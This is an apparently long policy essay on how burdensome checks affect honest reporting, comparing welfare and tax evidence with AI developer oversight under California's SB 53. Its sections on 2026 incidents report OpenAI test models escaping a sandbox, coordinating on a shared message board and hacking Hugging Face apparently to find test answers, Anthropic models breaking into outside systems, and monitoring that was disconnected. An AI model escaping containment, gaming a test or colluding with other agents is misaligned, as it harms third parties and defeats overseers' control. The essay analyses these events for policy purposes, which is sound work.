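Employers had little reason to expect a fine. The New York State Comptroller audited New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective" (results summarized in DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). Enforcement depended on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department in charge. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

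The department had also reviewed the audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods they used, and how employers posted the results. If all 17 are real, the department caught at most about one in 17. For these decisions, the department had not used its formal workbook for such reviews or asked the city's technology office for help, though both were available.

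The 17 are potential violations that nobody has ruled on, and one company may account for several. The city found all 32 companies through the audits they had posted, so they were among the most visibly compliant employers in New York, and the figure doesn't cover employers that posted no audit. It does suggest that a posted audit is weak evidence of a good one, much as in Gujarat, where the plants also chose and paid their auditors.

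An outsider also cannot tell how many of the 17 were evasion rather than mistakes by companies and auditors who were new to the work, because a careless auditor may leave out the same data as one who is trying to please a client. The Comptroller's findings would be more useful if the city had investigated them fully, but it refused to commit to doing so. It told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and lacked the resources to do more than respond to complaints. It did accept ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better reviews of audits and more use of interviews and software demonstrations.

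The city also declined to look for violations without a complaint. *Null Compliance* describes the department as lacking the power to do so, whereas the Comptroller concluded that the law allows it. Either way, the department would not question an employer until an applicant worked out that software had scored them, guessed that the law covered it and reached the right office.

AI developers have less room than New York's employers to decide that a law does not apply to them, because SB 53 defines its coverage by computing operations and revenue. They do have discretion over their safety frameworks, which they write themselves. The first public dispute under SB 53 was about the wording of one of these frameworks.

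### Did OpenAI break its own framework?

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the company's first release rated "High" for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities. A High rating brings several protections, including safeguards against misalignment. These are meant to catch a model that deceives its developer, hides what it can do or sabotages research when the company uses it heavily in-house.

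The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards. SB 53 forbids large developers from violating their own frameworks, so the group said OpenAI had broken the law. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, agreed that the framework's wording was clear. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

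OpenAI's defense relies on a note in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model. The company wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous, because it could be read as requiring the safeguards before internal use of any model with a High cybersecurity rating. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only if the model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability.

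The two sides therefore disagree about what the framework requires and what the model could do, but much less about what OpenAI had in place. The company was already monitoring its staff's use of the model, but only after the fact, and it concedes in the system card that this would not be adequate for a formal report on the safeguards for internal use. If the safeguards were required, OpenAI would have trouble showing that it had them.

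The evidence on autonomy in OpenAI's own report is mixed. The company admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes and the judgment of its internal experts. In simulated attacks on computer networks, the model completed 80% of the scenarios, compared with 53% for its predecessor, and OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make progress on hard cybersecurity tasks over tens of hours. But when the security company Irregular gave it a separate set of multi-stage attacks to plan and carry out, it solved none of them.

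OpenAI also applied two standards of proof. It gave the model a High rating for cybersecurity without definitive evidence, because it couldn't rule out that the model deserved one. For autonomy, it treated the lack of a clear demonstration as enough reason to go without the safeguards. If it had applied the cybersecurity standard to autonomy, it would probably have needed the safeguards. That is a fair criticism of OpenAI's caution, but it doesn't show that the company broke the law, because SB 53 doesn't specify how much proof a developer's framework must require.

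The case looks more like an honest dispute over a badly drafted commitment than evasion. OpenAI hid neither the rating nor the state of its monitoring, and the passage that its critics attacked comes from its own report. The timing reflects badly on OpenAI, though, because it explained what it had meant in the same document that announced the release. The Midas Project argued that it should have clarified the wording first. This seems right, because a promise does little to bind a developer that can decide what it means on the day it falls due. OpenAI could have formally amended the framework and published its reasons, but it presented its note as a clarification of the existing text, which it said it would make more explicit in future versions.

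Nothing in either side's account suggests that the verification burden played a part. No outside auditor was due, and the state had asked only for the usual documents. The safeguards would have cost money and perhaps taken time, but the firm would have borne that burden to keep its promise, even if it never had to prove it had done so.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but could not confirm or deny any investigation. SB 53 excuses a false statement that a developer made reasonably and in good faith, but it is less clear what happens when a developer reasonably misreads its own framework and then fails to follow it. A court ruling would help clarify this. An auditor in Illinois will face the same question in 2028 and will have less time than a court to answer it.

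### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model could hack in a supposedly sealed environment. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the software, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently looking for the answers to the test. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that around 1,200 agents (copies of the models working on their own) found a shared message board and that 700 of them joined the attack.

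A model that OpenAI was testing left the company's control and attacked Hugging Face for several days. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. This is close to the kind of event that people had in mind when they called for incident reporting. But at a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

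Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require that somebody was hurt or that a catastrophic risk materialized, so OpenAI's loss of control of its models was not enough for any of these three. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, concluded that none of them applied.

The fourth kind is a model's use of deception against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The institute doubted that this kind applied. The models did get around one of OpenAI's controls, the sandbox, but exploiting a software flaw is not obviously deception, as forging a log would be. The law also excludes behavior that a test was designed to bring about. OpenAI designed its test to make the models hack but not to make them escape, and lawyers could argue about which of these matters. The behavior must also show that catastrophic risk has materially increased.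 A developer would need to win only one of these arguments to avoid the duty to report.

So the failure to report was neither evasion nor avoidance. If the state is right, the law has a gap and did not require a report. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Newsom should have signed SB 1047, Wiener's earlier and broader bill. New York and Illinois modeled their definitions on California's and may well have copied the gap.

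California could still learn something from the summaries of internal risk that large developers must send it. According to *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, a web page of the state's Office of Emergency Services, these cover the developer's own assessments of catastrophic risk, so a developer may leave out an incident that it doesn't think bears on such risk. The summaries are also confidential, so outsiders can't check them. The European AI Office, by contrast, could demand the documents.

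A wider definition would not have solved the whole problem, because a developer can report only the incidents it knows about. OpenAI learned of this one because the victim had noticed it. If the models had broken into a company with weaker security, perhaps nobody would have known. On August 3, the attorneys general of 15 states, led by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), wrote to OpenAI that there had been earlier warnings, citing press reports that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests and that staff sometimes struggled to keep up with the data from several tests at once. If that is accurate, OpenAI was at risk of under-reporting because it wasn't looking closely enough, which no reporting deadline would have fixed.

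### What the other states did

The 15 attorneys general came from states without a frontier AI law. They wrote in their letter that OpenAI may have violated older laws on consumer protection and data privacy. They told the company to preserve its records of the attack, any earlier intrusions and staff concerns about testing, and warned that a court might punish it for losing those records. They also demanded that OpenAI protect employees who reported unlawful or harmful conduct.

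That is a heavier demand for information than any California had made publicly. A duty to preserve records makes concealment riskier, even though it doesn't show the attorneys general their contents. A company that deletes a file after such a letter commits a second offense, which is often easier to prove than the first.

The letter's last demand was that OpenAI stop running tests that prompt models to attempt advanced attacks until it could show that it could run them safely. The demand was understandable because the test itself had caused the damage, and the attorneys general left the company a way to resume. But if developers learn that disclosing an accident leads to a ban on the test that revealed it, they have a reason to test less or disclose less. Polinsky and Shavell found the same problem in their model of product risks, where a duty to disclose can lead firms to stop looking for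 them. Nobody has shown that any AI developer has reacted this way.

The attack also revived the argument about OpenAI's framework. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* that several experts thought the models had reached "Critical", the level above High. The framework commits OpenAI to halt further development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the rating, but said it was conducting a review with outside advisers and would publish the results.

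The definition of the Critical level again leaves room for doubt. It refers to a model that can find unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in well-defended systems, and Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, acknowledged that the flaws used against Hugging Face might not qualify. His argument about the February dispute was stronger. OpenAI had said then that GPT-5.3-Codex did not need the extra safeguards because it lacked long-range autonomy. The models that attacked Hugging Face had reportedly worked on their own for days, so that defense would be hard to use again in July, whether or not it was sound in February.

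Nolan describes the framework as a voluntary commitment, but SB 53 makes it binding in California. The state could therefore have had a case against OpenAI over the attack, even though it had no right to a report of it. To bring that case, the state would have needed to know what safeguards OpenAI had in place that week, and OpenAI's own employees were the people best able to tell it.

### Companies that told more than they had to

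Developers have published much about incidents that the law let them keep private, which suggests they are not simply hiding whatever they can. OpenAI announced on July 21 that its models were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. According to Mission Local, the details became public through OpenAI and a group of outside investigators, not through a state filing. Later in July, Anthropic said that its Claude models had also broken out of test environments and got into the systems of three outside organizations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

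OpenAI's announcement deserves somewhat less credit than it might seem to. Hugging Face had already found the intrusion and reported it to the FBI, so *p*, the chance that the truth would come out anyway, was already close to 1. A firm in that position has good reason to confess even if it cares only about money. The choice to bring in outside investigators is better evidence of candor, because OpenAI could have confessed to the attack without letting anyone else examine it.

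Anthropic's announcement is harder to judge because it came after OpenAI's, when reporters and officials were already asking about such incidents. Its value as evidence depends on whether the three organizations had noticed anything. If they hadn't, Anthropic disclosed something it could probably have kept secret. If California applied the same reading of SB 53 to these incidents, Anthropic had no duty to report them either.

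OpenAI also applied its own framework to itself when doing so slowed its work. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in August the company warned that an unreleased model, Astra, might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, and paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger controls. The article also quotes OpenAI as saying that its new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The pause suggests that OpenAI does not bend every rule to keep its schedule. However, it came a few weeks after an embarrassing public failure, and a developer may be stricter with itself then than usual.

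These cases can't show how honest developers are in general. The public learns only about incidents that companies disclose or others discover, so a list of known incidents makes disclosure look more common than it is. Still, developers in some of these cases reported more than the law required.

### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

In late August 2026 OpenAI called on California to strengthen SB 53. Its global affairs team wrote on LinkedIn that the law should require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another organization's security and expose its confidential information. That conduct closely matches what had happened at Hugging Face. The team also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout model development, so that models can't get around a company's internal controls.

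Several news reports treated this as a reversal, but they disagree about what OpenAI had reversed. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that the company lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. Engadget places its opposition in 2024, which would fit the earlier SB 1047 better, since SB 53 dates from 2025. The best-documented step is an August 2025 letter from OpenAI's head of global affairs to Governor Newsom (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*), which asked California to treat companies that follow certain federal or international frameworks as complying with state law. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados tras el incidente* points out that the letter never named SB 53, and suggests that the company changed its emphasis more than its position.

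The letter contains the clearest evidence so far that the verification burden affects what an AI developer does. OpenAI complained about the cost of complying with many different rules, and argued that large firms could absorb it but young companies often could not. The burden shaped what OpenAI asked of the governor, but there is no sign that it changed what the company told the state. A firm that dislikes a reporting duty can try to have it narrowed before it takes effect, which is lawful and much safer than filing a false report afterwards.

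Critics also saw a selfish motive in the new proposal. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that stricter rules could become a "moat" that protects OpenAI from smaller competitors. OpenAI had already paid for much of the monitoring it wanted the state to require, and its rivals might not have. Kimura added that the rules might still be needed. For now, a stricter law would mainly affect OpenAI's larger competitors, which can afford to comply. His worry about small companies would matter more if California lowered its revenue threshold.

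The proposal could be a good one even if OpenAI's motive is selfish, but it would then be weaker evidence that OpenAI is willing to be checked. The July attack showed that OpenAI didn't know what its models were doing, and monitoring would help with that. California would also have to widen its list of reportable incidents, or send someone to inspect the logs, for people outside the company to find out.

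In September OpenAI went a little further. It called for mandatory national rules and endorsed four California bills, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. One would create a framework for independent safety assessments and another would set standards for AI auditors. These descriptions match SB 813 and AB 1405, which the governor signed the same month. Under both laws, a developer may still decline to be audited.

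## How do regulated firms differ from individuals claiming benefits?

OpenAI complains about what compliance costs young companies. Researchers have much better evidence for a similar complaint about welfare programs, where forms, deadlines and interviews stop many people from getting help to which the law entitles them. But a person who gives up on a form usually loses money, while a firm that never files a report may lose nothing, so the welfare evidence alone doesn't justify lighter checks on companies.

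### The costs of claiming

Academics call these obstacles administrative burden. Moynihan, Herd and Harvey (2014) developed the concept in *Administrative Burden* to explain how citizens experience the state, and divided the burden into three kinds of cost. *Administrative Burdens in the Social Safety Net* (Herd and Moynihan, 2025) defines learning costs as those of finding out that a program exists and what it requires, compliance costs as the time and effort people spend on paperwork, and psychological costs as their emotional responses to dealing with the state.

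A cleaner with two employers who wants help with her grocery bills has to find out that her income is low enough to qualify, collect pay slips from both employers and explain her debts to a stranger. A company undergoing verification also faces exposure of its secrets and liability for what a check finds, which few claimants face. Herd and Moynihan's book *Administrative Burden* notes that the term may suggest business regulation, but focuses on people seeking public services.

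Burdens reduce take-up, the share of eligible people who receive a benefit. That might be acceptable if the people who dropped out were mostly those who needed the benefit least, and economists have argued that this can happen.

### Can a nuisance pick out the people in need?

A government that wants to help the poor cannot tell exactly who is poor, so some better-off people will claim too. Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, suggested that making a benefit unpleasant to claim can deter these better-off claimants. They called a requirement that serves only this purpose an "ordeal".

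Suppose a benefit would give one person 100 units of satisfaction and another only 10. If claiming it requires an ordeal that reduces each person's satisfaction by 11 units, the first person will still claim because she ends up 89 units better off, but the second won't because he would end up 1 unit worse off. The ordeal wastes 11 units of the first person's satisfaction, but the government no longer pays someone who would hardly benefit and can spend the money on people who need it more.

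Their other example shows how a restriction can help the person it restricts. A high earner pays a tax that funds a transfer to a low earner, but may choose to work less and pose as poor. If the low earner can work as much as he likes, a transfer above 1.25 would tempt the high earner to do this. The government could lower the income limit for the transfer, so that the low earner has to cut his earnings from 4.375 to 3.6 to qualify. That makes posing as poor less attractive, so the transfer can rise to 1.575. The low earner earns less than he would like, but he has more leisure and a larger transfer, and his satisfaction rises from 3.454 to 3.500.

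As Nichols and Zeckhauser state, the argument holds only if the restriction burdens impostors substantially more than it burdens the intended recipients. They thought that requiring welfare recipients to do menial work might meet this condition, because someone with no better options loses little, while an impostor would have to give up a hidden job. The condition fails if need makes the ordeal harder. In the first example, suppose that illness raises the burden of the form to 101 for the person who would gain 100, while the burden is only 5 for the other person, who is healthy. The ordeal then keeps out the person in need and admits the one who barely benefits.

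Social Security offices in the United States help people apply for disability benefits. Deshpande and Li (2019), in *Who Is Screened Out?*, found that when an office closed, applications in the surrounding area fell by 10% and the number of people awarded benefits fell by 16%. They present evidence that the timing of the closings was effectively random, which makes it less likely that something else happening in those areas caused the declines.

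Awards fell by 16% and applications by only 10%, so the closings disproportionately kept out people who would have qualified. Deshpande and Li estimate that each affected zip code lost 3.3 applications and 2.6 awards per quarter. Together, these figures imply that about half of applications succeeded before a closing, but that nearly 80% of the people who stopped applying would have qualified. The second figure assumes that none of the lost awards came from people who still applied but did it badly without help. The closings had the largest effects on people with little education and on people with moderately severe conditions. Crowding at the remaining offices seems to have deterred people more than the longer journey did.

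An experiment on food assistance provides some support for Nichols and Zeckhauser. *Take-up and Targeting* (Finkelstein and Notowidigdo, 2019) reports an experiment with 30,000 elderly people who were probably eligible for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the main American food benefit, but had not enrolled. Researchers told one randomly chosen group that they were likely to be eligible, told another the same and offered help applying, and left the rest alone. Over the next nine months, 6% of the people left alone enrolled, compared with 11% of those given only the information and 18% of those also offered help.

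The people who enrolled in response to the letters or the help received lower benefits and were less sick than the average person who had enrolled unaided. The burden had therefore kept out people in somewhat less need, as Nichols and Zeckhauser would predict. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo offer a less comforting explanation, that needier people may find it harder to choose what is best for them. Even among people offered help, 82% had not enrolled after nine months, and they may have included some of the neediest.

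The two studies also measured different things. Many of the disability applicants did not qualify, so Deshpande and Li could test whether the closings kept out those applicants rather than eligible ones. Nearly everyone in the food experiment probably qualified, and a burden that keeps out eligible people with less need still denies them a benefit the law provides.

Making the process more burdensome may not help either. *Ordeal Mechanisms in Targeting*, a field experiment with a cash benefit in Indonesia, found that an ordeal can make people select themselves as the theory predicts, but that making it slightly worse can burden applicants without improving the selection. The researchers estimated that waiting times would have to triple, to nine hours or more, before any improvement in selection became detectable.

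### Work requirements

In June 2018 Arkansas became the first state to impose a work requirement in Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. Adults aged 30 to 49 had to work 80 hours a month, do an equivalent activity such as job training or community service, or qualify for an exemption, such as for a disability. They had to report their status online every month unless the state could confirm it from its own records. Those who failed to comply or report for three months within a year lost their coverage.

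Sommers, Goldman and colleagues (2019), in *Medicaid Work Requirements*, compared telephone surveys of low-income adults from 2016 and 2018, with 5,955 respondents in Arkansas and three nearby states. Among people aged 30 to 49, coverage through Medicaid or the subsidized insurance market fell by 10.4 percentage points in Arkansas relative to the other states. Among other age groups, which the rule did not yet cover, it rose by 4.0 points relative to the same states, though that could be chance. A general decline in Arkansas therefore doesn't explain the result. The model that combined all these comparisons gave these estimates:

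| Outcome for Arkansans aged 30 to 49 | Estimated effect (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Covered by Medicaid or the insurance market | −13.2 | −23.3 to −3.2 |
| Uninsured | +7.1 | +0.5 to +13.6 |
| Employed | −1.1 | −8.7 to +6.5 |

The estimates are imprecise, but the state's own records support the finding that coverage fell. Arkansas had removed nearly 17,000 people from coverage by December 2018, about 12% of the 140,000 low-income adults in that age group. A federal judge halted the program in March 2019.

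Hardly any of these people were avoiding work. In 2018 only 3.9% of the age group, or about 5,500 people, neither met the requirement nor qualified for an exemption. Even if the state removed all of them, at least 11,500 others it removed had met the requirement or should have been exempt. This calculation relies on self-reported answers to a telephone survey, which only 14% of those contacted completed, but the error would have to be very large to change the conclusion.

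Learning costs seem to explain much of the loss. A third of the covered adults in the age group had heard nothing about the rule, and people without a high-school diploma were less likely to know about it than people with some college education. Only about half of those the state had told to report did so regularly. The most common reason people gave for not reporting was that they thought they did not meet the requirement. Only 22 people gave this reason, but their other answers showed that all of them did meet it. These people failed to report a good record, whereas a company that under-reports usually makes itself look better than it is.

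Recent evidence from Georgia also gives little support to work requirements. In July 2023 the state extended Medicaid to more low-income adults who met a work requirement. *Insurance coverage and employment after Medicaid expansion with work requirements* compared 3,303 low-income adults in Georgia with 14,148 in neighboring states that had not expanded Medicaid. Neither coverage nor employment increased in the first 15 months, according to BMJ Group's *Findings from Georgia suggest program goals have not yet been met*. Because Georgia was offering new coverage, enrolling too few people was enough for the program to fail, even if nobody lost insurance.

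A July 2025 federal law will extend Medicaid work requirements to most states from January 2027. Nebraska started on May 1, 2026 (Diana and Mudumala, 2026, *A Closer Look at Nebraska*). An association of health centers there usually enrolls about 15 people a month in Medicaid, but it enrolled none in May (Grabenstein, 2026, *As states face stricter Medicaid work requirements, Nebraska is an early test*). This is only an early warning because it covers one month at one organization.

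Supporters of Medicaid work requirements have a different aim from Nichols and Zeckhauser's. The federal agency that runs Medicaid argues that work brings a steady income, which leads to better health. Besser (2026), in *Comments from Richard Besser, MD, on Medicaid Work Requirements Interim Final Rule*, replies that work requirements do not increase employment. This slightly overstates the evidence. Sommers and colleagues cite older studies of food and cash benefits in which work requirements modestly and briefly raised employment but did not raise income. Besser's comment appears on the website of the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, which helped fund the Arkansas study.

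Supporters also hope to keep out people who should not be enrolled, which AcademyHealth's *A Decisionmaker's Guide to Competing Health Evidence* (2026) lists as a separate question from whether eligible people lose coverage. The Arkansas study didn't measure improper enrollment directly. But when fewer than 4% of people do not meet a requirement, even a perfect check can remove only those few, and a poorly designed one can easily remove more people by mistake.

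### What happens when nobody files

Someone who wants a benefit will claim it when

**aG > c**

Here *a* is the chance of approval, *G* is what the benefit is worth to the claimant and *c* is the burden of claiming. If a benefit is worth $3,000 and the chance of approval is 50%, the expected value of claiming is $1,500, so the claimant will bear a burden of $500 but will give up and get nothing if the burden rises to $1,600.

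A firm with an incident to report also weighs the burden of filing against the consequences of staying silent, as in the earlier reporting inequality, and conceals the incident if the burden is too heavy. It keeps its model, customers and revenue, and the state believes that nothing happened.

Claimants and firms both submit fewer forms to the state when the burden is heavier. But a claimant who doesn't file loses a benefit, while a firm that doesn't file risks only a penalty it might never have to pay. The table compares a typical claimant with a large company under a disclosure rule.

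| | Person claiming a benefit | Large firm under a disclosure rule |
|---|---|---|
| If nobody files | The benefit stops or never starts | The firm can usually keep operating |
| Who is harmed by a missing report | Mainly the claimant and the claimant's family | Often outsiders, such as customers or the public |
| Staff and legal help | Usually none, or a charity with limited time | Compliance staff, lawyers and consultants |
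| Control of the evidence | Limited, because employers, banks and doctors hold much of it | Extensive, because most records are on the firm's own systems |
| Ability to restructure | Small, such as working fewer hours to stay under an income limit | Large, such as delaying sales or changing the size of a training run |
| Dealings with the authority | Occasional, with little room to bargain | Repeated, with chances to appeal, negotiate and lobby |

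The first row explains why burden mainly leads to lost claims among individuals. Someone who doesn't claim a benefit breaks no law and hides nothing. The harm can still be severe. *Burden Reduction in a Social Safety Net Program Reduces Mortality* (Saunders, Herd and colleagues, 2025) studied what happened when Supplemental Security Income, a benefit for poor people who are old or disabled, became easier to claim. It estimated that the death rate among people who enrolled was about 39% lower. This effect is very large and comes from a single preprint, so it needs confirmation. The people at risk in this case were the claimants themselves.

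The other rows show how a firm that stays silent about an incident can also conceal it. The firm holds the logs, so it can decide what an inspector will find. Its lawyers can tell it the minimum the rule requires. If it expects to deal with the same regulator every year, it may want a reputation for honesty, but it will also learn which questions the regulator never asks. If the incident causes harm, people outside the firm may bear most of it.

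A burdensome procedure cannot sort firms the way it is supposed to sort people claiming benefits. People who badly need a benefit have the most reason to complete a long form. But an incident report usually brings the firm no benefit, and the worst incidents are likely to lead to the most questions. A heavy reporting burden therefore most discourages the firms whose reports matter most, which is the reverse of the condition Nichols and Zeckhauser set.

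A legislature can put a firm in a position more like a claimant's by withholding something until the firm files. New York does this on a small scale by barring large developers from operating a frontier model there without a current ownership statement. A developer that forgets to file may not operate its model, even if nobody inspects it. This approach would be harder to apply to incidents, because the state doesn't know when to expect a report. A firm that must file can also lie. Volkswagen needed a certificate to sell its diesel cars, and it cheated on the emissions test to get one.

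### People who cheat

Individuals also hide things from the state when they can. *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) describes a Danish experiment with more than 40,000 people who filed tax returns. The researchers randomly selected half for a thorough audit and did not audit the other half. The following year, randomly chosen people in both halves received letters threatening an audit.

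According to the working-paper version of *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, auditors found that people evaded tax on 0.3% of the income that an employer, bank or other third party had also reported to the tax authority, but on 37% of the income that only the taxpayer reported. Third parties reported 95% of all income, so the overall rate was about 2%. These rates count only the evasion that the auditors found, and the auditors could easily have missed cash payments that left no record.

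Most Danes seem to have been unable to cheat on their taxes, and NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* attributes the low overall rate of evasion to this more than to moral reluctance. An employee gains nothing by hiding a salary that the employer has already reported. A plumber who takes cash can hide some of it, and on average the people in the experiment hid a good deal of the income that nobody else reported.

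As the reporting inequality predicts, people who received the threatening letters reported more of the income that only they knew about. Kleven and colleagues found a larger effect when the letter stated a higher chance of an audit. Although the recipients were individuals rather than firms, they still responded to the chance of being caught.

The experiment suggests that control of the evidence matters more than whether the filer is a person or a company, which weakens any claim that people are honest and companies are not. A developer that rents its computing power from a cloud company is a little like the employee, since someone else has a record of how much it used. It is more like the plumber when it reports what happens inside its own test environments. Even outside records have limits. In Ecuador, firms accepted the tax agency's sales figures and then claimed higher costs.

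The kind of outside record that stops taxpayers from hiding wages can also spare claimants from having to prove their wages. Arkansas used existing data to confirm the work or disability status of two-thirds of its enrollees, who then didn't have to report each month.

### Firms that give up

Companies sometimes fail to claim money available to them, much as individuals do. American tax law used to let a company that made a loss deduct it from profits in earlier years and get back some of the tax it had paid. Alternatively, the company could use the loss to reduce its tax in later years. *The Costs of Corporate Tax Complexity* (Zwick, 2021) examined 1.2 million cases from 1998 to 2011 in which a company was eligible for an immediate refund of at least $1,000. Companies claimed the refund in only 37% of these cases, and received $187 billion of the $357 billion available.

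Claiming at once is usually the better choice. In Zwick's example, a company with a $100 loss and a 35% tax rate can get $35 now. If it waits two years to use the loss, and money loses 7% of its value each year, the saving is worth only $30.60. If it waits and fails before making another profit, it can get nothing. Zwick calculated that most firms that didn't claim gained nothing by waiting, and that many gave up more than 30% of the refund's value.

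Larger companies claimed more often, but even the largest missed nearly half of their chances.

| Companies ranked by average sales | Average sales | Average refund available | Share of refunds claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest 10% | $340,000 | $4,900 | 31% |
| 41st to 50th percentile | $1.5 million | $11,000 | 36% |
| 81st to 90th percentile | $8.7 million | $65,000 | 44% |
| 97th and 98th percentiles | $62.8 million | $580,000 | 46% |
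| Largest 0.1% | $29.6 billion | $143 million | 52% |

Paperwork alone doesn't explain this, because a typical claim took under seven hours of work, worth about 5% of a typical refund. For small firms, a better explanation is that they had nobody to tell them about the refund or nobody who knew how to claim it. Zwick followed firms that changed tax preparer and found that certified public accountants were 6.8 percentage points more likely than unlicensed preparers to claim the refund. A well-run firm might both hire a better accountant and claim more refunds, so he also looked at firms whose old preparer had died or moved at least 75 miles away, and found similar effects. Expert help mattered for small firms, much as it did for elderly people applying for food assistance. Among the largest tenth of firms, the preparer made no detectable difference.

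The largest companies seem to have had other reasons for not claiming refunds. Claiming a refund meant recalculating old tax returns, which could affect other taxes and credits. In his online appendix, Zwick also points out that the tax authority audits the largest companies every year and that these audits can stay open for many years, so a company might forgo a refund to avoid interfering with an audit. His evidence for this is mostly a few companies' annual filings, which describe open audits and disputed claims. If he is right, the burden of an audit led some very large companies to leave money unclaimed.

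These companies were in the same position as a person claiming a benefit. A company that didn't claim its refund lost its own money, broke no rule and left the government better off. Tiresome paperwork might lead the same company both to give up a refund and to hide an incident, but only hiding the incident would endanger anyone else. What the firm loses by staying silent matters more than how rich it is.

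### Small developers

Smaller AI developers share some of a claimant's problems. SB 53's duty to report incidents also covers frontier developers below the revenue threshold. Such a company can pay for a very large training run, but it may have spent nearly all its money on computing power and engineers. Perhaps nobody there has read the law or could recognize a critical safety incident. A Tax Foundation survey found signs that tax compliance costs weigh more heavily on smaller companies, although its sample was small and consisted of relatively large firms.

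A larger fine will do little to make a small developer report if it doesn't know it has a duty to, because it isn't weighing reporting against concealment. A phone line that developers could call to find out whether an event is reportable might produce more reports, just as information and help brought more people into SNAP. This comparison is only suggestive, because nobody has run such an experiment on AI developers.

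But a small developer still has a firm's incentives. It can keep operating if it doesn't report, it holds the evidence, and other people may suffer if its model causes harm. It may have more reason to hide an incident than a large company does, if one bad report could scare off the investor it needs to survive. Help with the form wouldn't remove that incentive, so regulators can't assume that every small developer that doesn't report is merely confused.

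### Light checks and useful checks

People on Medicaid in Arkansas lost their insurance because they didn't know about a rule or couldn't report that they had met it. This is a good reason to object to monthly reports from people on Medicaid, but it doesn't justify a lighter audit for a large AI developer, which can pay people to know the rules and keep the records. If a large developer fails to report an incident, it usually keeps its business, while the public goes without a warning.

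Small companies have a better case for relief from verification requirements, but reducing the requirements for everyone would also benefit companies that don't need it. A regulator worried about a developer with 40 employees can give that developer a simpler form or more time to file without exempting a company with billions of dollars in revenue from log inspections.

A check can be wasteful even if a large company can easily afford it. Suppose a regulator required every developer to submit a 300-page report each quarter, and nobody read it. If the reports cost $500,000 a year, a company with $5 billion in revenue would spend only 0.01% of its revenue on them. But they wouldn't help anyone detect concealment, and some of the engineers who wrote them could have spent that time reviewing the logs of AI agents. This waste is easy to overlook because people have little sympathy for a large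 company.

Arkansas also shows why a regulator should ask how much a check could achieve. Nearly everyone the work requirement targeted there already met it or qualified for an exemption, so enforcing it could add few workers. Nobody knows what share of AI developers are hiding incidents. Even if the share is small, one hidden incident could matter far more than one person wrongly enrolled in Medicaid, so a rare violation may still justify an expensive check if the check could find it.

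## How much access do AI auditors need, and what does it cost the developer?

Whether an audit can find a hidden incident depends largely on what the developer lets the auditor see. An auditor who can only query a model, as a customer does, learns little about how the developer uses it internally. One who can read internal messages and inspect data centers could learn almost everything, including secrets that a competitor or a foreign government would like to steal. Brundage and colleagues describe four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) between these extremes, ranked by how much an audit's conclusions depend on trusting the developer.

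### Four levels of access

| Level and length | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | What could go unnoticed | Feasible from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited: weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; the model's written reasoning; an outline of its safeguards; a few key staff | Most of what the company states | Any deliberate concealment; undisclosed systems; abilities that take unusual skill to draw out | Now |
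| AAL-2, moderate: months at least | Some of the model's internals; samples of training and test logs; computing records; past incidents; staff in several departments | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Problems outside the samples; long-running concealment; secret training runs | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high: several years | Every model in full; training data; any system or decision; internal messages about safety; continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Tampering with the monitoring; collusion among several parties; compromised hardware | Possibly early 2027 |
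| AAL-4, very high: continuous | All of this, plus logs that reveal tampering, checks on the chips, and inspections at short notice | That well-studied cryptography is sound | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Possibly late 2027 |

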